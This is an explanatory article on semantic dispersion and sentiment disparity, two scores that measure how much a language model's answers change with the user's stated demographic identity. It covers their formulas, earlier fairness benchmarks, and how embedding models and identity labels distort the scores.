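# Semantic dispersion and sentiment disparity: measuring how a language model's answers change with demographic identity, and how far the scores can be trusted

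## What the two scores measure and where they came from

Semantic dispersion and sentiment disparity measure how much a language model's answers change when the demographic identity in the prompt changes. An evaluator asks the model the same question many times, changing only the identity, such as the religion or age group of the person asking. Semantic dispersion measures how much the answers differ in content, and sentiment disparity measures how much they differ in tone. Neither score measures whether the differences harm anyone.

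Suppose a chatbot user pastes in a news story about the monthly US jobs report and writes, "I am a senior citizen. Tell me how this news article impacts me." A second user sends the same message with "a student" in place of "a senior citizen". The answers might differ in content, with the senior reading about interest on savings, the cost of living and part-time work, and the student about entry-level hiring and starting wages. They could also differ only in tone. Both could report that employers are hiring more slowly, but one could call this a worrying sign and the other a good moment to build skills. *GPF-LIVENEWS* (Haque, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used this prompt wording and both identity labels on fresh news stories, but the answers here are only illustrations.

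### From a set of answers to two numbers

An identity-conditioned response is an answer to a prompt that states or implies a demographic identity. Counterfactual prompts, such as the senior's message and the student's message, are copies of one prompt that differ only in the identity. Evaluators usually test every identity on a list. A response bundle is the set of one model's answers to one question, with one answer for each identity in a dimension such as religion. The socioeconomic dimension of Haque and colleagues has nine identities, from "ultra-rich" to "working poor", including "student" and "senior citizen", so each of its bundles holds nine answers. The identity-free prompt is the same question with no identity in it, and it serves as a reference point.

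Nobody can read thousands of bundles closely, so a separate program from the model under test, called the scorer, compares the answers. To compare content, the scorer turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, designed so that similar texts get similar lists.

A simplified embedding might have just two numbers, one for how much the answer deals with hiring and one for how much it deals with savings. If the student's answer is (4, 3) and the senior's is (3, 4), each can be drawn as an arrow from the origin, and the angle between the arrows is about 16 degrees. The cosine of that angle is (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 0.96, and cosine distance is one minus the cosine, here 0.04. An answer wholly about hiring, (5, 0), is at a right angle to one wholly about savings, (0, 5), so their distance is 1. An answer that covers the student's topics at twice the length, (8,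 6), points the same way as (4, 3), so its distance from the student's answer is 0. Real embeddings have far more numbers, and a single number rarely has such a clear meaning, but the geometry is the same. Semantic dispersion is the average cosine distance over all pairs of answers in the bundle.

To measure tone, the scorer gives each answer a sentiment score for how positive or negative it is. Haque and colleagues use VADER, which scores text from −1 to 1 using a word list and some rules for context. If the worrying answer scores −0.3 and the encouraging one 0.5, the range is 0.8. This range is one common form of sentiment disparity.

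Neither score shows who got the worse answer. Dispersion could be 0.04, or the sentiment range 0.8, whether the senior or the student was the one who got it, so someone has to read the answers to find out.

### Counterfactual fairness, and why text needs a scorer

The idea behind both scores is older than chatbots. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, called a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. In symbols, a predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

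$$\Pr[\hat{Y}(a')=y \mid x, a] = \Pr[\hat{Y}(a)=y \mid x, a]$$

for every outcome y and every other value a′. Here a is the person's actual protected attribute, such as their race, and x is whatever else the decision-maker observes. The right side is the chance of outcome y for the person as they are. The left side is the chance of the same outcome for the same person with the attribute switched to a′, along with everything that the attribute influences, while the person's background stays the same.

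In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of a certain race, who drive no more aggressively than anyone else. A car insurer that charges more for red cars then overcharges members of that race, even if it never asks about race. Its pricing does not meet the 2017 definition, because changing a driver's race would also change the likely color of their car, and therefore the price.

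Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, applied the idea to text by swapping identity words. They pointed to toxicity classifiers that labeled "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" nontoxic. The swap makes the test easy to run but narrow, because it changes only the identity word, while real seniors and students also phrase their questions differently and ask about different things. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, acknowledge the same limit in their own method, which swaps users' names. A model could pass every such test and still serve one group worse because of how its members write.

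An insurance price or a toxicity label makes the comparison easy, since two outputs either match or they don't. Paragraphs of advice almost never match. Chatbots can give different answers even to the same prompt from the same user, so a demand for identical text would fail every model on the market. What evaluators test instead is a looser condition, which Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, set out under the name counterfactual invariance:

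$$\mathbb{E}[t(M(x'), M(x''))] \leq \epsilon$$

Here x′ and x″ are a pair of counterfactual prompts, M(x′) and M(x″) are the model's answers, t is some measure of the difference between two texts, and ε is the largest average difference the evaluator will tolerate. The definition does not specify t, which could be the cosine distance between embeddings or the gap between sentiment scores. There is also no agreed value for ε; Xu and colleagues note the lack of consensus on tolerances in the related definition of group fairness. The judgment about fairness therefore depends in large part on which scorer and threshold the evaluator chooses.

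*Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (Doan, Chu and colleagues, 2024) points out that outsiders can rarely look inside closed commercial models. They therefore have to work from the answers, though looking inside the model might avoid all this.

### Two lines of earlier tests

One family of tests did not use free text. For *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) collected 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group named, such as a remark about a discovery "you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist" and the same remark about a male one. They gave the pairs to masked language models, which estimate the probability of hidden words, and counted how often a model gave the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability. An unbiased model would score 50%. The three they tested scored between 60.5% and 67.0%. The quality of the pairs is disputed. In the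 creators' own check, annotators accepted 80% of a sample. *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (2023) cites a later review by Blodgett and colleagues that found only 3% admissible, so the two checks almost certainly used different criteria.

*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tests models with 58,492 multiple-choice questions. In one, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old organize a book club, and the model must say who was forgetful. When the text doesn't give enough information to tell, the right answer is that nobody can know. When it does, models were up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate if the right answer fitted the stereotype than if it went against it. Answers are graded against a key, so no embedding or sentiment model can distort the result. However, the test is less realistic, because people mostly don't ask chatbots multiple-choice questions.

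The other line of work began by scoring the sentiment of generated text. In *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continue a sentence about a friend's occupation 1,000 times each for "baker" and "accountant". They compared the full distributions of sentiment scores and found that the continuations for "baker" were more positive. Doubts about using sentiment to measure bias appeared the same year. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) ran similar prompts about gender, race and sexual orientation, and found that two popular sentiment analyzers rated a sentence about someone working as a pimp for 15 years as neutral.

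Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *BOLD*, applied the approach on a much larger scale, using 23,679 sentence openings from Wikipedia that covered 43 groups. They scored the continuations with VADER, among other measures. Before scoring, they replaced people's names with "Person" and the names of professions, religions and ideologies with "XYZ", so that the scorer's bias for or against a group would not affect the result. The prompts are natural text, but they all come from English Wikipedia, and *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) counts this reliance on a single source as a weakness.

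Later work changed what evaluators compare. Bouchard (2024), in *Bring Your Own Prompts*, measured cosine similarity and sentiment differences between pairs of answers. The prompts came from the model's intended use instead of a fixed benchmark. In 2025, Xu and colleagues compared groups of answers instead of single pairs. Haque and colleagues then treated all the answers for one demographic dimension as one bundle. They drew their questions from live BBC and Reuters stories, partly because developers can end up tuning a model to a fixed test.

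### The person asking and the person described

In nearly all the older tests, the identity belongs to someone in the text, such as the astrophysicist or the baker, but in the jobs-report example it belongs to the user. Eloundou and colleagues call fairness toward the user "first-person" fairness and fairness toward people whom a system ranks or assesses "third-person" fairness. Doan and colleagues recount a case where the identity belongs to the person described. ChatGPT wrote recommendation letters that called a fictitious Kelly "warm and amiable" and a fictitious Joseph a "natural leader and role model".

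The two kinds of difference should be interpreted differently. It is hard to justify different letters for two job candidates who are alike except for their names, but when users tell a chatbot who they are, some difference in its answers may be good service. Eloundou and colleagues point out that a name is an unreliable guide to anyone's demographics, which is a reason to ignore it, but also that some personalization may leave users better off. For questions with a correct answer, *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) offers a workable test, namely whether removing the identity would change the facts, rules or constraints needed to reach that answer. Age, for example, matters to a question about pension eligibility but not to one about the boiling point of water. The test helps less with questions that have no single correct answer, such as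 what the jobs report means "for me".

In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) put the same 30 career questions to GPT-4 and LLaMA-3.1-70B, varying only the asker's age, gender and nationality across eight combinations. Neither model refused anyone. GPT-4 hedged significantly more with younger men, and LLaMA's sentiment varied more broadly across identities. To illustrate hedging, they contrast "You should take the lead on visible projects" with advice that opens with "You might consider, if appropriate". The two differ plainly in tone, but neither contains an obviously happy or unhappy word, so a sentiment score could easily miss the difference. The researchers counted hedging words separately.

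Users also reveal their identity without stating it. Some chatbots store a user's name, and *DAIQ* (2025) finds that models attribute gender or other demographic traits to people whose questions mention none. A prompt that states no identity may therefore still imply a particular reader, which would make it a less neutral baseline.

Studies differ widely on how much a stated identity affects a model's output. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that Llama3 and Qwen3 changed their answers with the user's identity in every application studied. In some applications, answers to more than half the questions differed between Black and White users or between female and male users. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) replaced the entire identity in prompts that asked a model to predict a group's opinions, and the predictions barely changed. In Mistral-7B-Instruct,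 the shift was 3.9% of the model's total error. These results can both be right, because the first study measured answers to users and the second measured the probabilities a model assigns to lettered options. A result on one task is weak evidence about another, and Bouchard also found that scores varied more between sets of prompts than between models.

### The measuring chain

Every score of this kind comes out of the same sequence:

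> counterfactual prompts → answers → scorer → one number → human reading

Error can enter at each step, and the wording of the prompt alone can determine the result. Eloundou and colleagues describe a request for 5 projects in "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or an engineering field. ChatGPT's mix of education and engineering projects varied with the user's name. When they changed "5" to "some", the mix became the same for both names. An evaluator who tested only one wording would have reported either a clear name effect or none, depending on the wording.

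A model's answers vary by chance, and this affects the scores. For Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, Bouchard reports an average cosine similarity of 0.900 between paired summaries of dialogues, and of 0.510 between paired continuations of openings such as "The man should work as" and "The woman should work as". Bouchard takes the low figures on these open-ended prompts as a sign of systematically different treatment. That probably explains some of the gap, but two continuations of the same opening would not match closely either, and the similarity figure alone is not enough to separate different treatment from chance.

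The scorer also adds errors. A scorer that only counts words cannot distinguish "The cat chases the dog" from "The dog chases the cat", an example from Xu and colleagues. Classifiers can also be biased. Bouchard notes that toxicity classifiers raise more false alarms on text that mentions minority groups, which is the kind of text these tests produce.

Averaging the distances between pairs of answers hides how the differences are distributed across identities. A bundle for seven religions contains 21 pairs of answers. If one model singles out one religion and treats the other six identically, 6 pairs differ, while if another model splits the religions three against four, 12 pairs differ. For the same distance between the two kinds of answer, the first model gets half the dispersion of the second, although many people would find its behavior more troubling.

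Finally, the reader has to decide whether the senior and the student should have received different accounts of the jobs report. Careful readers may well disagree.

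## From answers to a semantic dispersion score

The scorer rescales every embedding to length 1 before averaging the cosine distances in a response bundle. The embeddings usually come from a neural network, but the same arithmetic works with simpler vectors. Haque and colleagues use TF-IDF vectors, which contain word counts weighted so that words common to many texts count less.

Rescaling means dividing each number in an embedding by the embedding's length, so the student's answer from the jobs-report example, (4, 3), which has length 5, becomes (0.8, 0.6). The cosine between two rescaled embeddings is just the sum of the products of their matching numbers. In symbols, the dispersion of a bundle is

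$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - z_i \cdot z_j\right)$$

Here n is the number of identities, z_i is the rescaled embedding of the answer for identity i, and z_i · z_j is the cosine between two answers. A bundle of n answers contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the fraction in front turns the sum into an average.

Suppose a model explains a news story to a middle-class reader, a working-poor reader and an ultra-rich reader. The cosine is 0.9 between the middle-class and working-poor answers, 0.8 between the middle-class and ultra-rich answers, and 0.7 between the working-poor and ultra-rich answers. The distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so D = 0.20.

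### The same score from the average answer

There is a second way to get the same number, without comparing any pairs. Average the rescaled embeddings, number by number, to get a mean vector m. If all the answers point in the same direction, m has length 1. If they point in different directions they partly cancel, and m is shorter. The dispersion is

$$D = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(1 - \lVert m \rVert^2\right)$$

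where ‖m‖ is the length of the mean vector. To see why, square the sum of the n embeddings. The result contains each embedding multiplied by itself, which gives n ones, and each pair's cosine twice. In the example that makes 3 + 2×(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) = 7.8. Dividing by n² = 9 gives a squared mean length of 0.867. Then 1 − 0.867 = 0.133, and multiplying by 3/2 gives 0.20 again. The factor n/(n−1) is there because the squared length also compares each answer with itself, at a distance of zero, which would otherwise pull the score down.

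The shortcut saves work on large sets, since 1,000 answers form 499,500 pairs but have only one mean. It also implies that D is 0 when all the answers point the same way and can't exceed n/(n−1), which is 1.5 for three answers and 1.125 for nine. TF-IDF vectors contain no negative numbers, so their D can't exceed 1.

Ebrahimi, Shahbazi and Asudeh (2024), in *REQUAL-LM*, use a mean vector for a different purpose. They send a model the same request several times, average the embeddings of the outputs, and treat the output closest to the average as the most reliable. Their measure of reliability, the cosine between an output and the mean, is related to dispersion. If the embeddings have length 1, the average of these cosines equals the length of the mean vector, which is 0.93 in the three-reader example. A low D therefore means that the answers lie close to their average.

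### What the average hides

Now suppose a model gives every identity the same answer except one, whose answer lies at distance d from the rest. Only the n−1 pairs that include this identity differ, so

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \times (n-1)\,d = \frac{2d}{n}$$

The same treatment of one group gets a lower score the longer the list of identities. The lists of Haque and colleagues have between five and nine identities, which is enough to matter:

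| Dimension | Identities | Pairs | D if one identity stands apart | D if the identities split as evenly as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 5 | 10 | 0.40d | 0.60d |
| Geography | 6 | 15 | 0.33d | 0.60d |
| Race; religion | 7 | 21 | 0.29d | 0.57d |
| Gender and sexuality | 8 | 28 | 0.25d | 0.57d |
| Socioeconomic | 9 | 36 | 0.22d | 0.56d |

If only the answer for socialists differs, it must lie 0.125 from the other political answers to produce a score of 0.05, whereas a lone differing answer for senior citizens must lie 0.225 from the other socioeconomic answers. An evaluator who reads only the highest-scoring bundles would therefore be more likely to miss a model that singles out senior citizens than one that singles out socialists. Multiplying each score by n/2, where n is the number of identities, would correct this but distort the scores for even splits, which hardly depend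 on n.

The score also depends on which labels are in the list. The political list contains both "Liberal" and "Democrat", which a model may well treat alike. If the model singles out conservatives, deleting "Democrat" raises D from 0.40d to 0.50d, although the model's behavior hasn't changed. Evaluators should therefore be wary of comparing scores from different identity lists, even for the same model and question.

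Averaging over bundles dilutes the signal further. With six dimensions and seven prompt wordings, Haque and colleagues get 42 bundles from each model for each news story. If the answer for one socioeconomic identity differs from the others in only one bundle, the average over all 42 rises by only about 0.005d.

To find out which identity received the unusual answer, an evaluator can average the distances from each identity's answer to the others. In the three-reader example, this gives 0.15 for the middle-class answer, 0.20 for the working-poor answer and 0.25 for the ultra-rich answer, and the mean of the three is D. When one of nine answers is at distance d from the other eight, and those eight are identical, its average is d while each of the others has d/8, so the outlier is easy to find.

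Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, went further and published the distances pair by pair. They put over 12,000 election questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024, and opened some versions with statements such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". On average, Gemini models reacted most to such changes, followed by Claude and then GPT models. To see which statements mattered, they drew a heatmap for each model, with each cell colored by the average distance between two versions of the prompt. Models treated certain groups alike, and their answers for some groups were close to those they gave when no identity was stated. Cen and colleagues infer that models implicitly regard those groups as more representative of the general population. That is possible, but a model that ignores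 a label, or declines the question in the same stock words whoever asks, would produce the same closeness.

Even the full set of distances has no direction. It can identify the ultra-rich reader's answer as the outlier, but it can't show whether that answer is more useful or more condescending than the others. Haque and colleagues also compute a silhouette score as a secondary check, but it measures how cleanly the answers fall into clusters, so it doesn't give a direction either.

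### Distance from the identity-free answer

Some evaluators compare the answer for each identity with the answer to the identity-free prompt, instead of comparing identities with one another. They can then see how much stating an identity changes the answer, and which identities change it most.

The average distance from the identity-free answer and the dispersion can give very different results. If a model gives all nine socioeconomic identities the same answer, and that answer lies 0.15 from the identity-free one, the average distance is 0.15 but the dispersion is 0. Answers can also be much further from each other than from the identity-free answer. If the answers for two identities each lie 0.05 from it, but on opposite sides, the distance between them is 0.195, almost four times as large, because doubling a small angle roughly quadruples the cosine distance. An evaluator who looked only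 at distances from the identity-free answer would miss this gap.

*Unmasking Implicit Bias* (Tan and Lee, 2025) applied this measure to role-played conversations. GPT-4o wrote 100 short scenarios in settings such as workplaces, healthcare and housing. In one, Alex asks a cautious supervisor, Blake, for permission to present a project to senior management. The model under test had to reply to Alex as Blake, in a few sentences of dialogue. In half the scenarios, Blake had power over Alex.

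Tan and Lee then gave each character an identity, so that a Hispanic Blake might reply to a Caucasian Alex, and tried every combination within each demographic axis. The paper mentions nine axes but lists eight. Those eight give 111 combinations, and adding the identity-free version makes 112 replies per scenario and 11,200 per model. An embedding model converted each reply into 768 numbers, and the researchers averaged the cosine distance from the identity-free reply over the 100 scenarios.

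They tested GPT-4o mini and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. All five are small and now old. The next table shows Blake's identity in the combinations nearest to and farthest from the identity-free reply, and the number of models, out of five, for which that identity was nearest or farthest.

| Axis | Nearest | Farthest |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Middle-aged (4) | Old (4) |
| Disability | Abled (5) | Mentally disabled (5) |
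| Gender identity | Male (2), female (2) | Non-binary (4) |
| Nationality | Native-born (4) | Immigrant (3) |
| Political stance | Centrist (3) | Conservative (4) |
| Religion | Atheist (4) | Buddhist (4) |
| Race | Caucasian (3) | Mixed |
| Physical appearance | Average-looking (3) | Mixed |

Tan and Lee conclude that models have a "default persona", which is a middle-aged, able-bodied, native-born, Caucasian, atheistic man with centrist views. The evidence is stronger for some of these traits than for others. The claim about men rests on Alex, who was male in the nearest combination in all four of those models, while male and female tied for Blake. "Middle-aged", "centrist" and "average-looking" are also the midpoints of their scales. If a model shifts its tone gradually with age, the middle-aged reply will fall between the young and the old one, and probably near the reply given when no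 age is stated, even if the model has no default persona. The results for disability and nationality are harder to explain this way.

Stating almost any identity changed the replies. For GPT-4o mini, the average distance was 0.116 on the most sensitive axis, disability, and 0.096 on the least sensitive, race. For LLaMA-3.1, the distances on the same two axes were 0.200 and 0.151. In all five models, the average distance on the least sensitive axis was about three quarters or more of that on the most sensitive. Much of the distance therefore probably comes from adding any description at all to the prompt.

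The averages also combine very different individual cases. When an old Blake addressed a young Alex, Gemma-2's three largest shifts had distances between 0.535 and 0.623, more than twice the model's average on any axis. In one, Alex asks for feedback on a sensitive social media post. The identity-free Blake is gruff but asks what Alex is trying to say and promises the truth. The old Blake calls Alex "honey" and suggests that Alex work it out alone. But a large distance did not always mean a worse reply. Replies from a Buddhist Blake and from a migrant worker both moved far from the reference, but the language model that graded them considered only the Buddhist ones an improvement.

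Tan and Lee measured bias as the standard deviation of these distances within each axis, which shows how unevenly the identities change the reply. For four of the five models, it was higher in the scenarios where Blake had power over Alex, by 3% for GPT-4o mini and up to 42% for LLaMA-3.1. For Qwen-2, it was 9% lower. As described above, this measure can miss differences between answers, because two identities equally far from the reference on opposite sides have a standard deviation of zero, however different their answers are.

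The experiment also differs from a user telling a chatbot who they are. The model played Blake and replied to Alex, and Blake's identity affected the replies more than Alex's did. A chatbot user is in Alex's position, so the larger effects in this study reflect how models portray people rather than how they respond to users.

Cohen-Inger, Zaady and colleagues (2025), in *DiFair-LLM*, rank groups by their distance from a neutral prompt and add statistical tests that don't assume a normal distribution. Across eight models, they found minimal differences for gender but significant ones for age, especially for older adults, and for ethnicity, where certain non-Caucasian groups had the largest gaps. The result for older adults fits Tan and Lee's. The two studies differ somewhat on ethnicity, since race was the least sensitive axis in three of Tan and Lee's five models. A ranking identifies the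 outlier, and each group's distance from the reference doesn't shrink as more groups are added. But some group always comes last, even if the gaps are trivial, so an evaluator needs the distances as well as the ranks.

### Average similarity of counterfactual pairs

If there are only two identities, a bundle has one pair and D is simply the distance between the two answers. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *LangFair*, offer a free Python package that works with such pairs. It searches an organization's own prompts for words that mention a group, swaps them using a word list (for example "he" for "she"), and sends both versions to the model. One of its metrics is counterfactual cosine similarity, which Bouchard defines as

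$$CCS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(V(Y_i'), V(Y_i''))$$

where N is the number of prompt pairs, Y′ and Y″ are the two answers to a pair, and V is the embedding model. Similarity runs in the opposite direction from dispersion, so a CCS of 0.90 corresponds to an average distance of 0.10. The package includes word lists for gender and for race and ethnicity, and users can supply their own for other attributes.

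This metric measures how similar the answers for two particular groups are across a whole use case, on the prompts that the organization really uses. No third group can dilute the result, but the metric averages over prompts, so a large difference on one prompt in a hundred can still disappear. An evaluator with nine identities would need 36 separate scores, one for each pair, or would have to average them and lose the same information that D loses.

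All five models tested showed the gap that Bouchard found between dialogue summaries and open-ended sentence openings, and their scores on each set were within about 0.06 of one another. Scores varied much more on a third set of prompts, which stated an opinion about a group and asked whether the model agreed. They ranged from 0.647 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.842 for Gemini-2.5-Pro. High similarity on such prompts is hard to interpret, because a model that refused them all in the same words would score a perfect 1. Bouchard recommends the metric only where answers should be the same for both groups, as with summaries, and not for clinical advice that may properly depend on a patient's sex.

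### Spread within one identity

All of these measures compare answers across identities or with a reference. An evaluator can also collect many answers about a single identity and measure how far apart they are. The same formula works, where n is the number of answers about that identity, but the score then measures variation within one identity rather than differences between identities.

A low spread between identities suggests that the model treats groups alike, but a low spread within one identity can be a sign of stereotyping. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey, calls this homogeneity bias. It describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote stories about members of different groups, and those about Chinese people included references to kung fu. One such story might be harmless, and the problem appears only when many are alike. The survey also cites Lee and colleagues, who found that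 models describe socially subordinate groups, particularly racial ones, more uniformly than dominant groups. A response bundle with a single answer per identity can't reveal this uniformity.

How much the answers should vary depends on what they represent. Real people provide a standard when a model simulates survey respondents, but there is no such standard for advice to a chatbot user. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026) measures the chance that two people from the same group answer a question differently, and compares it with the same chance for simulated people. This is again an average over pairs, with each pair counting as 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they match. The closer the simulated figure is to the human one, the better, so too much variety counts against the model as well as too little.

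The spread among repeated answers to the same prompt is within-identity noise, and it affects how to read D. Suppose two models both have a dispersion of 0.20, but repeated answers to one identity lie 0.02 apart on average for the first model and 0.19 apart for the second. The first model's answers clearly change with identity, while the second's vary nearly as much when the same person asks twice. Xu and colleagues found that this randomness caused the cosine similarity of counterfactual answers to vary strongly. Haque and colleagues subtract an estimate of the noise from D where they have repeated answers.

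Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025), in *Prompt Fairness*, measure the two kinds of spread separately. They call the unpredictability of a model's answers to one group's prompts "subgroup sensitivity", and the difference between two groups' answers "cross-group consistency", although a higher value means less consistency. Their prompts imply an identity through style rather than stating it. A language model rewrote each question in its own approximation of how Black and White men and women write, with five versions per group. The researchers embedded the answers, sorted them into four clusters, and compared how often each group's answers fell into each cluster. The differences between groups were mostly between 0.14 and 0.22, with a maximum of 0.28. These values aren't comparable with cosine distances. When the researchers removed the demographic cues from the prompts and combined several generated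 answers, the largest difference fell to 0.22.

Comparing clusters can reveal differences that don't show up in average embeddings. Suppose a model encourages half of the students who ask about the job market and warns the other half, but gives every senior a balanced answer. The average embeddings for students and seniors could be almost the same, but the proportions of their answers in each cluster would differ sharply. However, this method doesn't measure differences between answers in the same cluster, and the evaluator must choose the number of clusters.

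## How embedding models distort the dispersion score

Semantic dispersion is only meaningful if answers with the same content get similar embeddings and answers with different content don't. Embedding models often fail at both. Repeating the user's identity in an answer can move its embedding away from those of answers that give identical advice, which raises the score. Reversing one recommendation in a long answer may barely change the score. The size of these errors depends on the embedding model, so two models can give very different scores for the same answers.

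### Answers that repeat the identity

Suppose a model gives every religious group the same advice about debt, but opens each answer by naming the user's religion ("As a Buddhist, you should..." or "As a Catholic, you should..."). The different openings make the answers' embeddings differ, even though the advice is the same.

This error can raise the score a lot because it affects every pair of answers, not just the pairs that include one group. In a bundle for seven religions, repeated labels that add 0.03 to the distance between each pair raise the score as much as if one group's answer were 0.105 from each of the others.

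Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025) illustrate the problem in *What is in a name?* with three very short stories. In the first, Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. The second tells the same story in other words, with Jelani in place of Alejandro. In the third, Alejandro tracks the injured bird and eats it. Of 14 embedding models, 13 placed the first story closer to the third than to the second. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the first story had a cosine similarity of 0.808 with the third and 0.741 with the second. Because the second story also rewords the first, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the name.

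A larger experiment in the same paper avoids that problem. It used plot summaries of films and books, with 20 copies of each that differed only in the names of people and countries. The average cosine over all 190 pairs of copies was between 0.68 and 0.89, depending on the embedding model, so texts with identical plots had a dispersion (one minus that average) of 0.11 to 0.32. Even when only people's names changed, and all the names came from a single country (Spain, France or India), the averages were still between 0.75 and 0.93. The effect on a response bundle is probably smaller, because plot summaries repeat names throughout, while a chatbot may mention the user's religion only once.

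The usual remedy is masking, or removing the identity words before embedding the answers. Manchanda and Shivaswamy had a language model delete all names from ten sets of three paragraphs, built like the bird stories. They had written these paragraphs so that names and meaning would conflict. They measured AUC, the chance that a random pair with the same meaning scores as more similar than a random pair with different meanings. Guessing would give 0.5. Before masking, the 14 embedding models scored between 0.07 and 0.71, and only one beat 0.5. After masking, all of them scored at least 0.94. Because the paragraphs were designed to mislead the models, the low scores exaggerate how badly they do on ordinary text.

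An evaluator can also replace identity words with a placeholder, as Dhamala and colleagues did with "XYZ" before scoring sentiment. Manchanda and Shivaswamy found this slightly less effective than deleting the words, and the results depended on the placeholder's wording. Every answer in a response bundle should get the same placeholder, since different ones would distort the dispersion score again.

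Masking identity terms misses indirect references to identity. A list containing "Buddhist" and "senior citizen" will not catch "your sangha" or "at your age". A longer list would catch more of these phrases, but it might also remove real differences in advice. For example, if a model tells only seniors about pensions, masking "pension" would remove part of the content. But if it uses a temple as an example for one user and a church for another, the difference may be superficial.

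*Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) shows how much depends on the choice of what to mask. When cultural markers were masked in stories about people of different nationalities, the stories became more alike on two measures of word overlap. Stories about different nationalities were then more than 70% as similar as stories about the same nationality. The markers evidently accounted for some of the difference between nationalities, but not all. It seems safest to mask only the identity labels and their direct variants, and to report the score both with and without masking.

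### Traces of identity that masking leaves behind

Embeddings can contain information about identity even after careful masking. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) embedded the resumes, essays, recommendation letters and transcripts from 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy. A simple statistical model trained to predict each applicant's gender from these embeddings reached an AUC of 99.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

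That figure is high partly because the documents still contained names and pronouns. When the researchers obscured these, along with cues such as "Mrs." and "waitress", the AUC fell to 81.3%, which is a better measure of what masking misses. Some of the remaining signal is probably real content. For instance, most of the applicants with degrees in economics, business or engineering were men, and it isn't an error for an embedding to reflect someone's degree.

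A high AUC also doesn't show how much dispersion would change. The predictor can depend on just the few numbers that reveal gender, while the cosine is computed from every number in the embedding. Gender could be perfectly predictable from a component too small to change the cosine by even 0.01.

Search systems provide more direct evidence, because many rank documents by how close each document's embedding is to the query's. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,723 pairs of questions about news stories. Both questions in a pair addressed the same aspect of the same story, but one leaned left and the other right. All five embedding models returned more articles that matched the questioner's politics. The effect was small, between 0.023 and 0.045 on a scale where 2 would mean each side saw only its own articles.

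The researchers also rewrote 4,999 health questions with features of African American Language, and the matching doctor's reply then ranked lower. Both effects largely remained after a statistical control for the words typical of each group. But both also appeared with a method that only matches words and uses no embeddings, so vocabulary alone can produce them. The automatic rewriting added some noise, which probably inflates the effect of dialect.

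The dispersion score can therefore rise when a model adapts its style or political vocabulary to the user but gives the same advice. Masking a few labels will not prevent that. Rewriting all the answers in one neutral style might help, but when Tang and colleagues tried a similar fix, translating the dialect questions back into mainstream English, the gap did not close.

Isley and colleagues replaced the embeddings with scores on 396 criteria developed with admissions staff. Predictions of gender from these scores reached an AUC of only 61.7%. An evaluator could similarly list the points that an answer might contain and check which answers contain them. This takes more work, and the language model that does the checking may have its own biases.

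### Groups that embedding models place close together

Embedding models learn associations between groups and traits from human writing. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019) compared how close embeddings of different groups were to embeddings of various attributes. It found mixed evidence of humanlike bias, and only limited evidence in BERT, then a recent model. Manchanda and Shivaswamy cite *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (2024) as finding that many embedding models link particular occupations to particular genders.

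Such associations can make some pairs of identities look more alike than others. If an embedding model places "Catholic" nearer to "Protestant" than to "Buddhist", answers that repeat these labels will show the same pattern, even if the advice is identical. An evaluator might then conclude that the chatbot treats Catholics and Protestants alike and Buddhists differently. This problem could affect the heatmaps of Cen and colleagues, in which certain groups appeared close together, if the answers repeated the labels.

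Using several embedding models is a partial check. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, asked ChatGPT for 52,000 texts of about 30 words each, such as stories and biographies, about American men and women of four racial or ethnic groups. They used BERT embeddings to measure how similar the texts about each group were. Texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans, by 0.33, 0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations. The difference between women and men was only 0.037. They repeated the measurement in six other ways, using other layers of BERT and its relative RoBERTa as well as three models designed for comparing sentences. The results on race and gender held up each time.

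This makes it unlikely that the result is a quirk of one embedding model, but all seven measurements could still share a bias. For example, ChatGPT may mention race more often when a character belongs to a minority, and the repeated phrase "African American" would then make those texts more similar under any embedding model. The repeated label reduces the spread here, whereas in a response bundle the labels differ between answers and increase it. Masking the labels and measuring again would show how much of the result depends on them.

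### Reversed advice and changed figures

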